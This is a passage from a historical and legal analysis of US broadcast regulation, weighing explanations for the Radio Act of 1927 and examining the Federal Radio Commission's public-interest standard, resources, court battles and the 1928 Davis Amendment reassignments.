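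Hazlett's explanation is that everyone with influence gained from licensing. Established broadcasters wanted the government to stop admitting competitors, which would raise the value of the channels they held. Politicians wanted some control over a powerful new medium. If courts had kept recognizing rights by priority, broadcasters would have owed Congress nothing, and newcomers could have claimed any empty frequency. Under the Act, broadcasters accepted a duty to serve the public interest and in return got free channels and protection from new competitors. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) calls this exchange of free licenses for public-interest commitments a "social compact."

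The industry's lobbying is consistent with this. The National Association of Broadcasters had already asked for a licensing test that favored existing stations, and the industry resisted every measure that would have made room for more stations. The 1925 conference voted down a proposal to extend the band from 1,500 to 2,000 kHz, which would have increased the number of channels by about half. Ernst, who opposed the bill, wrote in April 1926 that despite its language about the public, the bill operated "for private profit and for stabilization of investment."

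Hazlett thinks the refusal to widen the band shows that the broadcasters wanted to protect themselves from competition. They said that existing receivers could not tune to the new channels. Hazlett replies that if the weaker stations had moved to those channels, people with old sets would have had a clear band to listen to, and anyone who wanted more could have bought a new set. This answers the objection about receivers well, but it doesn't address the amateurs who were already using those frequencies. Hoover's record also doesn't consistently fit a plan to protect incumbents. Years before the breakdown, in the article calling for legislation, he asked Congress to open the government's reserved range, 600 to 1,600 meters, to the public.

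The more serious accusation is that Hoover let the disorder grow in order to get his law. In a passage that Moss and Fein quote, Hazlett writes that chaos "was strategically introduced into the political process." A Hoover Institution book review summarizes his later work as arguing similarly that Hoover caused the interference by deciding to stop enforcing rights to the airwaves. Hazlett's evidence includes Hoover's recollection that the success of voluntary regulation had kept Congress from acting. The remark shows that Hoover knew order had made legislation harder to get, but it doesn't show that he wanted disorder, and he wrote it decades later about the years before the collapse. Hoover also had fewer choices in July 1926 than Hazlett implies. Hazlett faults him for consulting Donovan instead of appealing the Zenith ruling, but he probably couldn't have appealed. Letters between Hoover,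 the Justice Department and the broadcasters from June and July 1926 would be much better evidence of his intent than a memoir.

Charlotte Twight's *What Congressmen Knew and When They Knew It* (1998) argues, as Moss and Fein report it, that *Oak Leaves* could not have been pivotal because Congress was moving toward a law months earlier. The record supports her, since both houses passed their radio bills before Donovan gave his opinion, and the House passed its bill before the earlier Zenith ruling. Each had therefore voted for federal licensing before the breakdown began.

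Hazlett replied in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998) that Twight's paper endorsed his view while claiming to criticize it, and he repeated that the case "helped motivate Congress." He could give up that claim, because the bargain he describes doesn't depend on *Oak Leaves*. By his own account, the broadcasters pursued the same goal before, during and after the breakdown. The ruling and the disorder may still help to explain the timing, since the House and Senate could not agree on a bill in July 1926 but had done so by February 1927. Aitken takes a middle position. He considers a single state trial court ruling weak support for so large a claim, but notes that contemporaries discussed it widely and that it might have become the general rule.

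### Or fear of a monopoly over opinion?

Moss and Fein accept that Congress understood property rights and knowingly rejected them, but they give a different reason. They argue that legislators feared a few companies would buy up the stations and control what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, competitors could found new ones, but if it bought the stations, "the public will be helpless to establish others." Ewin Davis of Tennessee, a senior Democrat on the House radio subcommittee, called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future."

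Worries about who would control broadcasting predate the breakdown of 1926. Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that no person or group should ever have the right to decide what reached the public by radio. A spokesman for independent stations warned the same committee about a monopolist who would permit only one kind of religion, one kind of politics and one kind of soap.

A market would not have calmed such fears, because it sells channels to whoever will pay most. Moss and Fein compare this to a market in votes. Such a market would end any shortage of votes, since people who cared about an election could buy them from people who didn't, but it would defeat the purpose of voting. They also argue that incumbents had no reason to want the Act's ban on foreign control of stations, because excluding foreign buyers could only lower the price of a station. This is a fair but small point, since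 the ban also excluded foreign competitors.

Speeches are weak evidence of motive, because a legislator protecting incumbents would also have talked about the public. Moss and Fein admit this, adding that if the speeches were a cover, the speakers "put on a phenomenal show." Some of the people they cite also fit their argument poorly. The independent stations had a commercial reason to attack their larger rivals, and Johnson, who made the case best, opposed the House bill because he thought it did too little to prevent monopoly. Both sides cite Couzens's questions, Hazlett to show that senators were concerned with who got the valuable channels, and Moss and Fein to show that they feared monopoly. Couzens seems to have had both concerns. He asked whether one buyer could take over all of Chicago's broadcasting, and he objected to "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast."

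Fear of concentration is a reason to limit how many stations one company can own, but it isn't obviously a reason for officials to choose among applicants on their merits or to give the winners their channels for free. Congress could have let people own channels and capped the number per owner. Moss and Fein concede that the drafters never fully explained why antitrust law would not be enough.

### What would separate the theories

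Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, a sequel to the 1990 article under the same main title, proposes testing the two accounts by how Congress responded once it saw licensing at work. If legislators mainly feared concentrated control, they should have objected when the commission favored large commercial stations and networks. If they had made a bargain with the incumbents, they should have left the commission alone. Congress had watched the commission for seven years when it reenacted the radio law in 1934, and Hazlett concludes that it was getting what it had wanted.

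Re-enactment is a sensible test but an imprecise one, because Congress may have renewed the law out of inertia or because it thought the results tolerable. Moss and Fein suggest that regulators saw the commercial networks as bland and therefore unlikely to dominate political debate. But Congress did step in with the Davis Amendment of 1928 when it disliked the regional distribution of stations, so its failure to act as firmly against the networks is some evidence for Hazlett. The strength of that evidence depends on who gained from the reassignments of 1928.

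License fees allow a clearer comparison of the two accounts, because a fee would have taken back part of the rent without giving any company more control over opinion. A legislator worried only about monopoly had no reason to oppose one. An American Bar Association committee proposed fees in 1927, and the commission drew up a fee schedule in 1929 at the Senate's request. The House passed a fee bill in 1932, but it never became law. This favors Hazlett's account of why channels stayed free of charge, although the House vote shows that Congress was not united behind the bargain. Moss and Fein have the better evidence on why Congress refused to let anyone own a channel. Legislators were demanding a ban on ownership before the breakdown, and the ban gave incumbents less security than the courts were beginning to offer them.

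## What power did the Radio Act of 1927 give the government?

By July 1926 both houses of Congress wanted federal licensing, but they disagreed over who should do it. Representative White's bill gave the power to the Secretary of Commerce, as Hoover's fourth conference had recommended, while Senator Dill's bill gave it to a permanent independent commission. Many senators did not want one cabinet officer deciding who could broadcast, especially when the officer was Hoover, a likely candidate for president.

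The negotiators agreed to try one arrangement and then the other. Under the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, a five-member commission would license stations for the first year. The Secretary would then take over all its powers except revoking licenses, and the commission would continue part-time. Its members, paid $10,000 for the first year, would then earn $30 for each day they worked. They would rehear any decision by the Secretary that someone appealed, and decide any application that someone protested within ten days of its filing. Every channel was already occupied, so most applications for new stations would probably have drawn protests, leaving the Secretary with the routine work.

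The House approved the compromise on January 29, 1927, and the Senate on February 18. The handover to the Secretary never took place. Congress gave the commission another year in March 1928 and extended its powers indefinitely in December 1929, so Dill's version won in practice.

### The commission's powers

The Act reversed almost every answer Donovan had given Hoover. The commission could sort stations into classes, assign each one's frequency, power and hours, and decide where it could be located. It could change a station's frequency, power or hours without the owner's consent if it judged the change would serve the public. A station that broke a commission rule or license condition faced a fine of up to $500 for each offense, and anyone who violated the Act itself risked a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. The Act also made it a crime to ignore assigned hours, which Zenith had done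 without punishment in 1926 because it was not clearly a crime then.

The commission could also prescribe "the nature of the service" each station provided and require stations to keep records of their programs. Another section denied the commission any power of censorship. The Act does not explain how officials could prescribe a station's service without judging what it broadcast.

Congress kept the position on ownership it had taken in December, including the waiver. The Act provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof." A broadcasting license could last no more than three years. The commission could revoke one early only for specific causes, such as a false statement in the application, and the owner could suspend the revocation by asking for a hearing. Refusing to renew a license was easier. The commission had to offer a hearing, but it could refuse without showing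 that the station had done anything wrong if it was not convinced that renewal would serve the public. The length of a license therefore mattered more than the power to revoke it, and at first the commission usually issued licenses for only 90 days.

Licenses were still free, and owners could still sell their stations, but the commission now had to consent in writing to any transfer of a license. The act barred foreigners from holding licenses, along with companies in which they voted more than a fifth of the stock. In a war or national emergency the President could close any station or take it over, with compensation to the owner.

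The provision against monopoly was narrow. The commission had to refuse a license to any company that a federal court had finally found guilty of monopolizing radio, but only for conduct after the Act took effect. Congress set no limit on the number of stations one company could own. These restrictions were surprisingly weak for a law that, in Moss and Fein's account, grew out of fear that a few companies would control what Americans heard. The commission could still refuse a license to a large owner on public-interest grounds, but it did not have to.

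### A test made for railways

The commission had to grant a license if it found that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." Otherwise, it had to give the applicant a hearing. The Act did not define the phrase. The order of its words varies from section to section, which suggests that the drafters did not attach a separate meaning to each word.

Kahn traces the phrase to public-utility law. State utility laws, and from 1920 federal railway law, required companies to get a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before building certain new lines. Lawmakers worried that if two railways served a town with enough traffic for one, both would struggle and their customers would pay for the duplication. An official deciding on a certificate could look at the traffic, the cost of the new line and the capacity of the old one. The company that got the certificate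 had to carry anyone's freight at regulated rates, so shippers had little reason to care which company it was.

Radio was different in each of these respects. There were already too many stations, so the commission usually had to decide which of several should have a channel, rather than whether a town needed another. Listeners cared a great deal who won, because a church's station and a department store's station broadcast different things. The winner had no duty to carry anyone else's message, except that the Act required a station that gave time to one candidate for office to offer the same opportunity to that candidate's rivals. An official comparing the service of two stations therefore had to compare what they chose to broadcast.

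### How the commission filled in the phrase

The commission gave its first general interpretation of "public interest, convenience, or necessity" on August 23, 1928, while it was reviewing stations whose renewals it had questioned. In the statement, which Kahn reprints, the commissioners declined to define the phrase. They said that nobody could foresee every case and the Supreme Court would probably settle the meaning gradually. They compared it to "unfair methods of competition," a similarly broad phrase that the Court had upheld in another statute.

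They did offer some principles, and the engineering ones were fairly clear. Having fewer broadcasters was better than letting listeners suffer interference. Some channels should go to powerful stations that could reach remote farms, and others to regional and local stations. An owner who did not adequately control a transmitter's frequency did not deserve a license.

Other principles concerned programs. The commission reasoned that a big-city station playing mostly phonograph records gave people something they could buy in a shop, and took up a channel that another station might use for original programs. It thought that reading out merchandise prices usually annoyed listeners, although Iowa's broadcasters had partly persuaded the commissioners that people there found the prices useful. It also thought rival owners wasted airtime when they used it to abuse each other. The commission would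 also consider an applicant's character, finances and past record.

The most consequential part of the statement, at the end, made the test "a matter of a comparative and not an absolute standard" because there were far more applicants than channels. The stations that gave the least service would have to make way for those that gave the most. A station could obey every rule and please its audience and still lose its place to a better one. Holding a license already was no protection, since the commissioners said they had renewed everyone's at first only to find out which stations deserved to stay.

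In its *Great Lakes* decision of 1929, the commission also asked what kind of utility a broadcaster was. If a station was like a telephone company, it would have to carry anyone's message at rates the government set. The commissioners rejected this comparison because they thought that accommodating everyone who wanted to speak might require thousands of stations, and that these speakers would crowd out the better programs. They instead compared a station to an electric company, whose duty is to its customers. The government does not make an electric company buy coal from everyone who offers it, as long as its customers get good service.

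Under this analogy, the owner was free to decide who spoke on the station, and the commission judged whether the programs were good. The comparison was imperfect because, as Kahn notes, people pay an electric company directly but do not pay an ordinary station. A broadcaster's income came from advertisers, whose interests could differ from those of listeners.

A utility may not discriminate among its customers, and the commissioners concluded from this rule that stations had a duty to serve "the tastes, needs, and desires of all substantial groups" in fair proportion. A well-rounded station would offer classical and lighter music, religion, education, news, weather, market reports and discussion of public questions. The commission did not say how many hours each should get.

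A station devoted to one creed or cause could not easily meet that standard. The commissioners called these "propaganda stations," but said they did not mean the term as an insult. The band had no room for every religious, political and economic school to have its own station, so licensing a few would give them an unfair advantage over the rest. All of these schools would have to reach the public through general stations instead. The commissioners blamed the Intercity ruling for the propaganda stations already on the air, and thought it unjust to close them all. But general stations would get the better assignments, and many religious stations would have to accept part-time hours on inferior channels or broadcast only by day.

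The fairness argument has some merit, because with about 90 channels for the whole country, giving one church a station meant refusing others. But the commission's solution worked only if general stations were open to unpopular views, and their owners decided who got airtime. The commissioners answered that listeners could complain, and that the commission would review each station's record when it applied for renewal. This made the commission responsible for judging how fairly stations had treated different opinions.

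The commissioners were also more lenient toward advertisers than toward churches. They admitted that the same objection applied "in a sense" to advertising, which also served a private interest, but they allowed it because it paid for the programs. A station funded by advertisers could therefore count as a general public service, while one funded by a congregation to spread its beliefs usually could not. An appeals court sent the case back in 1930, but the commission's interpretation of the public interest survived.

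### Did the phrase set any standard?

In the Zenith case, Judge Wilkerson had found that Congress set no test for dividing time between stations. Two years later, in *White v. Federal Radio Commission* (1928), broadcasters argued before him that the new Act's test was too vague. He declined to block one of the commission's orders while the case continued. He concluded that the test was not too vague, and that building and running a station under the old licenses gave its owner no property right against proper federal regulation.

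Wilkerson gave no reasons for these conclusions, so his opinion leaves it largely unclear how five words had solved the problem he saw in 1926. He did say that an order would be void if the commission denied a fair hearing, contradicted indisputable evidence, or relied on facts that could not legally support its decision. These limits prevented some arbitrary conduct, but they gave the commission no guidance on which qualities to value in a station.

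The Supreme Court took up the question in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933), another case that Kahn reprints. By then the Davis Amendment required the commission to divide broadcasting facilities fairly among the states in each zone according to population. Illinois had 55 percent more than its share, and Indiana had 22 percent less. WJKS, in the steel town of Gary, Indiana, applied for 560 kHz, a frequency that two Chicago stations shared. WIBO was a commercial station with 55 employees that had cost about $346,000, and WPCC belonged to a church.

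The commission's examiner heard the evidence and recommended rejecting WJKS's application. The commissioners instead gave WJKS the frequency used by two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC, and ended both stations' licenses, although neither had broken a rule. They found that WJKS served a region of 800,000 people, most of them foreign-born, with programs for their communities, citizenship talks and safety advice for steelworkers. They also found that Chicago listeners could get programs similar to those of WIBO and WPCC from other stations. An appeals court reversed the decision, but the Supreme Court restored it.

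Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the public-interest test was not "a standard so indefinite as to confer an unlimited power." Its meaning came from its context, including the nature of radio, the quality of the services offered and, in this case, the benefit to each state's listeners. Broadcasters had invested knowing that the government could reassign their channels. The commission had to consider the claims of existing stations, but it could decide how much weight to give them.

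The facts of the case made this question easier. The Davis Amendment gave the commission a numerical measure that the 1927 Act had lacked, and Indiana had the stronger claim by that measure. The justices did not have to say how to use the phrase to choose between two stations in the same state whose owners held different opinions.

Strict court review could have made up for the loose standard, but Congress narrowed that review. The 1927 Act let the appeals court in Washington hear new evidence and replace the commission's decision with its own. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to hear a radio case, saying that the lower court had been acting as a second regulator rather than a court. In response, Congress limited appeals to questions of law and made the commission's findings of fact binding if substantial evidence supported them. The Federal Judicial Center quotes an expert who in 1938 called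 the chance of a successful appeal "infinitesimal."

By then, judges were starting to ask the commission for fuller explanations. In *Saginaw Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1938), the appeals court held that the commission had to state the facts behind its conclusion that a station would or would not serve the public interest, such as how much interference the station would cause. This made decisions easier to check, but the commission could still choose which facts should count most.

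### The Supreme Court in 2025

The Supreme Court considered the nondelegation objection again in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The justices upheld the program by six votes to three. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must follow and the limits of the agency's power, and the majority found that Congress had done both.

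Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion cites with approval *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), which upheld the FCC's authority to regulate radio in the public interest. She wrote that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute it appears in, rather than referring to the general welfare. The statute in this case let the FCC add its own principles to protect "the public interest, convenience, and necessity." The majority saw no constitutional problem with this because any new principle also had to be consistent with the rest of the law.

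The majority did not approve the phrase as an agency's only guide. The law also specified who should benefit, and the majority read it as limiting subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already common in American homes. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, argued that even these criteria were too loose to control how much money the agency could raise, and that weighing them was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but suggested a stricter rule for agencies whose heads the President cannot freely remove, though he did not think the FCC was one of them.

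Nondelegation challenges almost always fail. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Court has struck down statutes on these grounds only twice, both times in 1935. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the justices are losing interest because they have found other ways to restrain agencies. They no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over major decisions. These doctrines help to determine whether an agency has a power at all, so they would be much less help to a broadcaster who lost a comparison that the Radio Act plainly allowed the commission to make.

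### Flexibility and discretion

The best argument for an open-ended standard is the fate of the 1912 Act, whose detailed rules were badly out of date within ten years. The 1927 standard also had to cover amateurs, aircraft, ships and experimental stations, as the commissioners pointed out in 1928. A year later they were using that standard to limit television in the broadcast band, because few listeners had the equipment to receive television. They also said they would not let a broadcaster use a signal that only special receivers could pick up. Congress had written no rule on either subject. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2025, when it observed that a subsidy program defined as providing a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago.

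Applicants could not know in advance what would win, because the commission's principles often conflicted and it had no fixed way of ranking them. In the Gary case, the examiner and the commissioners applied the same test to the same evidence and reached opposite results. A station owner facing that uncertainty has a reason to guess what the commissioners like and broadcast more of it, even if they never give an order about programs.

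Changing technology is a convincing reason to leave decisions about frequencies, power and equipment to the commission, but a much less convincing reason to let it choose among speakers. Better transmitters could change how many stations fit in the band, but not whether a church or a department store should have one of the places. Congress could have dealt with that choice in the Act, for example by reserving some channels for religious and educational stations, and still left the engineering to the commission.

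## Was the Federal Radio Commission equipped for its task?

The commissioners who had to apply this open-ended standard first met on March 15, 1927. They had one year to fit 732 stations onto 89 channels, and they had no money. Eugene Sykes, a judge from Mississippi, opened the meeting on instructions radioed by the chairman, Admiral William Bullard, who was still on his way from China. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1932), Sykes then warned President Coolidge, "I'm just a lawyer and don't know a thing about radio." Coolidge replied that he had picked the other four for their knowledge of radio, and Sykes to keep the commission within the law.

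Three of the Federal Radio Commission's first five members were gone by the end of November 1927. The Senate had confirmed only Bullard, Sykes and John Dillon in March, while Henry Bellows and Orestes Caldwell started work without confirmation or pay. Dillon died on October 8, Bellows resigned on October 31, and Bullard died on November 24. The commission reported that for several months afterwards Sykes was its only living member confirmed by the Senate. The Senate did not confirm Caldwell and three new members until March 30, 1928, two weeks after the commission's original year had ended.

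### Money, staff and short licenses

The Budget Bureau asked for funds three days after Coolidge signed the Act, in a supplemental estimate for the Federal Radio Commission (1927), but the commission started without an appropriation. It relied on Hoover's Commerce Department, although many senators had wanted a commission because they did not trust Hoover with licensing. He lent it rooms, and in its first full year, to June 1928, $50,000 of its $102,186 came from the department's budget for enforcing the radio laws.

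The commission's annual reports show how it grew:

| Year to June 30 | Funds | Staff at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | $102,186 | 31 |
| 1929 | $355,183 | 90 |
| 1930 | $295,440 | not reported |
| 1931 | $450,000 | 132 |
| 1932 | $465,380 | 124 |
| 1933 | $872,000 | 237 |

The commission gave nearly every station in the country a new assignment in June 1927, before it had a legal or engineering division. It had no legal division until June 25, 1928, and no engineering division until August 1 of that year. Two weeks after its first general counsel started work, it began hearings on whether 164 stations deserved to stay on the air.

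More money did not immediately fix this. The commission left about $80,000 of its funds unspent (Federal Radio Commission, 1929), and Congress gave it about $60,000 less the next year. The commission complained that its temporary status had restricted hiring and planning (Federal Radio Commission, 1930), which probably explains some of the unspent money. The large increase in 1933 is less impressive than it looks because the commission had just absorbed the Commerce Department's Radio Division, whose inspectors had been doing much of the field work all along (Federal Radio Commission, 1933).

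For more than three years, the members of the Federal Radio Commission heard cases themselves, holding 240 hearings in the year to June 1930. In September 1930 the commission began assigning hearings to examiners because they had left members too little time for other work (Federal Radio Commission, 1931). In February 1931 it started giving written reasons whenever it ruled against someone.

Short licenses let the commission put off hard decisions. The licenses of June 15, 1927, lasted 60 days. Orestes Caldwell explained that nobody could predict from theory how far each station's signal would carry. He said the commission wanted to see how its assignments worked in winter, when radio waves travel best, before it committed itself. It renewed the licenses twice, then kept extending them until November 11, 1928. After that it issued 90-day licenses, although the Act allowed terms of up to three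 years.

In April 1931 the commission lengthened license terms from three months to six. It thought broadcasting had settled down, and it wanted to stop some 600 renewals from falling due on the same day four times a year. Broadcasters had been asking for yearly licenses, according to *Federal Radio Commission*, a press item from that spring. But short terms were useful to the commission because it had few penalties milder than revoking a license or refusing to renew it. Fines required a prosecution, and it could not suspend a license. In 1930 it asked Congress for power to suspend licenses for up to 30 days, because many offenses did not deserve revocation or a refusal to renew.

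### A mandate renewed year by year

Louis Caldwell, the commission's first general counsel (not Commissioner Orestes Caldwell), wrote in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission* (1930) that ten men had held the five seats since 1927. Congress had twice cut the members' intended six-year terms to one year. At the end of each year, he wrote, congressional committees put them through "gruelling inquisitions as to their conduct and their views." He also described constant political pressure in all kinds of cases, usually from members of Congress.

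He was defending a record that was partly his own, but the dates support him. The law that extended the commission for a second year, signed on March 28, 1928, also contained the Davis Amendment, which required equal shares for the five zones. Two days later the Senate confirmed the four members who had been awaiting confirmation. Legislators were deciding whether the commission would survive and who would sit on it while they told it how to distribute stations. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a study of outside influences on the commission, describes an agency without resources of its own, exposed to pressure from Congress, the large broadcasters and their trade association.

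Turnover continued after 1928. Two members resigned early in 1929, and their seats stayed empty until May. Radio Broadcast's *A Well-Balanced Federal Radio Commission* (1929) welcomed the nomination of two experienced radio men, one of them an engineer who had advised the commission, but neither took office. The Senate instead confirmed a former head of the Army Signal Corps and an engineer who practiced patent law. The members' jobs became more secure after Congress made the commission permanent in December 1929, and in February 1930 they received terms of two to six years. Flannery's *Commissioners of the FCC 1927-1994* (1995) lists two later arrivals, Thad Brown in 1932 and James Hanley in 1933, which brought the total to twelve men in seven years, of whom only Sykes served throughout.

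### Where the technical advice came from

The Federal Radio Commission had no engineers of its own, and it began with four days of public hearings in the spring of 1927. It listed witnesses from General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T and several makers of receivers, along with the chief consulting engineer of the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), the first big network. The National Association of Broadcasters sent its lawyer. The Chicago Federation of Labor, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Moody Bible Institute and the amateurs' league also took part, but many of the engineers who spoke worked for companies with a stake in the outcome.

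The commission's later advisers were a more mixed group. J. H. Dellinger, who became its chief engineer in August 1928, came from the government's Bureau of Standards, and the Army and Navy lent officers. C. M. Jansky taught at the University of Minnesota. Others were private consultants, and Edgar Felix had represented the magazine *Radio Broadcast* at the 1927 hearings. L. E. Whittemore had the clearest conflict of interest. Stewart (1929), in *Radio*, lists him on the engineering staff of AT&T, whose telephone lines carried network programs between stations.

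Engineers and broadcasters disagreed over how to carry out the Davis Amendment. In the spring of 1928 a group of mostly engineers drew up two plans. Both divided the 90 channels into exclusive ones for stations averaging 20,000 watts, regional ones for about 500 watts, and four local ones for about 100 watts. One plan had 50 exclusive channels and the other had 30. A conference of engineers chaired by Dellinger endorsed the plan with 50. The trade associations of broadcasters, dealers and manufacturers sympathized with the engineers' aims but asked the commission to change existing assignments as little as the law allowed. The commission settled on 40 clear channels and a general reshuffle, which was neither group's first choice.

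The advice reflected more than the industry's wishes. Interference gave even a disinterested engineer good reason to favor a few powerful stations with channels to themselves, since nothing else reached remote farms at night. But engineering could not determine which owners should get those channels, and the commission's closeness to broadcasters is harder to excuse on that question. Louis Caldwell had spoken for the Chicago Tribune, the owner of WGN, at the 1927 hearings. In April 1928 he represented several other stations in the discussion of the Davis Amendment, and two months later he was the commission's general counsel. He may well have been the best-qualified lawyer available, but stations facing removal that summer had reason to wonder whether he still held his former clients' view of broadcasting.

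### General Electric and the appeals court

The commission sometimes ruled against powerful companies. General Electric's WGY, a 50,000-watt station in Schenectady, New York, had used 790 kHz since 1923. In the reassignment of November 1928, the commission gave each of the five zones eight clear channels. It assigned 790 kHz to the western zone for KGO in Oakland, California, a 10,000-watt station that General Electric also owned. WGY could stay on the channel but had to stop broadcasting at sunset in Oakland. On average, that meant going silent at 7:56 p.m. in December and 10:32 p.m. in June, during the hours when most people listened.

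General Electric appealed, arguing that the order took its property and that full-time service from WGY was in the public interest. Martin (1929), in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, rejected the property argument for the appeals court in Washington. He reasoned that Congress could regulate radio, and that the terms of WGY's licenses suggested a reasonable limit on its hours would be lawful. But he found this limit unreasonable. General Electric had put $1.5 million into the station and used it to develop new equipment. More than two million people lived within 100 miles, and many of them depended on WGY for reliable reception.

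The commission answered that its assignments formed a single plan, and that giving WGY full time would leave the northeastern zone with nine full-time clear channels while every other zone had eight. Martin did not think one exception would seriously damage the plan. The court ordered the commission to renew WGY's license on the old terms.

Martin was probably right that silencing WGY would hurt many people, but he was badly placed to judge how much harm the alternative would do. He admitted that the court had "but little information concerning station KGO," and nobody in the case represented the listeners far from both stations, who were most at risk of hearing a whistle from interference. If other stations could win exceptions by showing that they were valuable to their own neighbors, the commission could not have maintained any national plan.

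The court was acting under the 1927 Act, which let it "alter or revise" the commission's decisions and enter whatever judgment it thought just. The Supreme Court declined to decide this case in 1930, which led Congress to limit appeals to questions of law that July.

The commission then won most of its cases in the appeals court, which upheld it in all nine decided in the year covered by Federal Radio Commission (1932) and in twelve of fourteen the year after. The judges could still overturn a decision they considered arbitrary or capricious. They did so by three votes to two in the Gary, Indiana, case, holding that a state's quota was no reason to close stations that were serving the public. The Supreme Court reversed them in 1933 and left the commission with much more freedom than it had had in the WGY case.

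### How much interference did it remove?

The commission solved the simplest problems within weeks. On April 30, 1927, Bullard reported that the six Canadian channels were clear and that the 129 stations broadcasting between channels had new assignments. The June reassignment then put stations in the same city at least 50 kHz apart, which greatly reduced interference in places like New York and Chicago. This was a considerable achievement for such a small office. General Electric had spent about fifteen times as much on WGY alone as the commission received for the year to June 1928. Museum.tv's *Federal Radio Commission* quotes a 1929 statement in *Radio News* that no federal commission had ever faced so great a task in so short a time.

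Distant stations on the same channel still produced whistles, which the commission said were "ruining reception in rural areas, and indeed in all parts of the country." It had expected this, saying in May 1927 that no plan could end interference unless at least 400 stations left the air. But the Act gave it no way to buy stations out, and it feared that closing them by order might be unconstitutional. By June 1928, 47 stations had given up their licenses voluntarily, and the commission had approved 32 new ones. It did not remove or reassign stations on a large scale until later that year.

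Better equipment eventually reduced much of the remaining interference. In 1931 the commission ordered stations to keep within 50 hertz of their assigned frequencies, a tenth of the error it had allowed in 1928. The frequencies of two stations on one channel could then differ by no more than 100 hertz, which produces a low hum instead of a whistle. The commission issued the order after broadcasters agreed unanimously at a hearing that they could meet a stricter limit.

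The commission also relied on broadcasters for harder decisions. In November 1927 it told stations between 600 and 1,000 kHz to clear up interference among themselves by sharing time, cutting power or other means, and promised hearings only where that failed. Hoover had worked in much the same way, though without the legal power to act if stations refused. A station that wanted a better assignment also had to name another that should give it up. In most of the 51 hearings held between July 1927 and March 1928, stations on the affected channel opposed the applicant.

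Rivals for a channel gathered the evidence, which saved the commission's tiny staff a great deal of work but favored owners who could afford lawyers, engineers and trips to Washington. In 1931 the commission noted that stations with good channels often had to defend themselves against one applicant after another, and that the law gave them no way to recover the cost. It began grouping related cases to reduce travel. A richer commission could have collected more of its own evidence, but it would still have needed to consult the companies that employed so many of the country's radio engineers.

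### Why Congress replaced it in 1934

Congress abolished the commission mainly because it wanted one regulator for telephones, telegraphs and radio, not because of the commission's shortcomings. A bill to create a single regulator was already pending when Louis Caldwell wrote in 1930. In 1933 a committee set up by Commerce Secretary Daniel Roper recommended a single agency, and President Roosevelt asked Congress for one the following February. The Communications Act of June 19, 1934, moved interstate telephone regulation from the Interstate Commerce Commission to the new Federal Communications Commission and gave it the radio commission's work. The Federal Communications Commission (1936) described its job as regulating "communication by wire and radio" so that service would reach everyone as far as possible.

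Congress could merge the agencies without a new policy on broadcasting, and it carried over the public-interest test, the limits on licenses and the ban on censorship almost unchanged. Keeping the old wording also had a practical advantage, because the Supreme Court had upheld the test only a year earlier and a new one would have reopened the question of its validity. The new commission had seven members with seven-year terms, and two of them, Sykes and Thad Brown, came from the old one.

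## Who gained and who lost when stations were reassigned in 1928?

In its first year the Federal Radio Commission moved stations around but closed few of them. Congress forced a larger change in March 1928 with the Davis Amendment, named after Representative Ewin Davis. It required the commission to divide licenses, frequencies, hours and power as equally as possible among the five zones, and then among the states in each zone by population.

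Figures for June 1928 in the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928) help to explain the amendment's appeal in the South:

| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (square miles) | Stations | Total power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129,110 | 128 | 228,135 |
| Second (Pennsylvania to Michigan and Kentucky) | 28.1 | 247,517 | 112 | 109,990 |
| Third (South) | 28.1 | 761,895 | 116 | 59,535 |
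| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658,148 | 206 | 162,805 |
| Fifth (West) | 11.3 | 1,774,437 | 134 | 67,145 |

The South had slightly more people than the Northeast but only about a quarter of the Northeast's transmitting power. The commission denied discriminating against the South. The South had few stations when the commission took office, and it submitted fewer applications than the other zones.

Giving each zone an equal share was a crude remedy, because a station's service depends on distance and the zones differed greatly in size. Each zone had eight clear channels. That gave the West one for every 1.4 million people and the Northeast one for every 3.4 million, but each western channel had to serve about 222,000 square miles, compared with 16,000 for each northeastern one. Congress dropped the equal-share rule in 1936.

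The commissioners disagreed about how fast to act. The amendment called for equality "when and in so far as there are applications," and the chairman, Ira Robinson, took this to mean gradual change as applications came in. The other four thought Congress wanted an immediate reallocation. The amendment also dealt only with regions and did not specify whether a zone's channels should go to department stores, churches or universities.

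### Notice to 164 stations

The commission first had to decide how many stations would remain. In General Order 32, on May 25, 1928, it listed 164 stations whose renewal applications it found unconvincing, 91 of them in the overcrowded Midwest. Each had until July 9 to come to Washington and show that it served the public interest. About 110 stations appeared and another 14 sent affidavits. The commissioners split into two panels, heard roughly ten stations a day, and finished in under two weeks.

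The Federal Radio Commission closed 26 stations after considering the evidence and 32 more whose owners had not defended them. Four owners gave up their licenses, which brought the number of closures to 62. Five stations stayed on the air by merging with others, 12 had to cut their power substantially, and four went on probation. The other 81 stations under review received no penalty.

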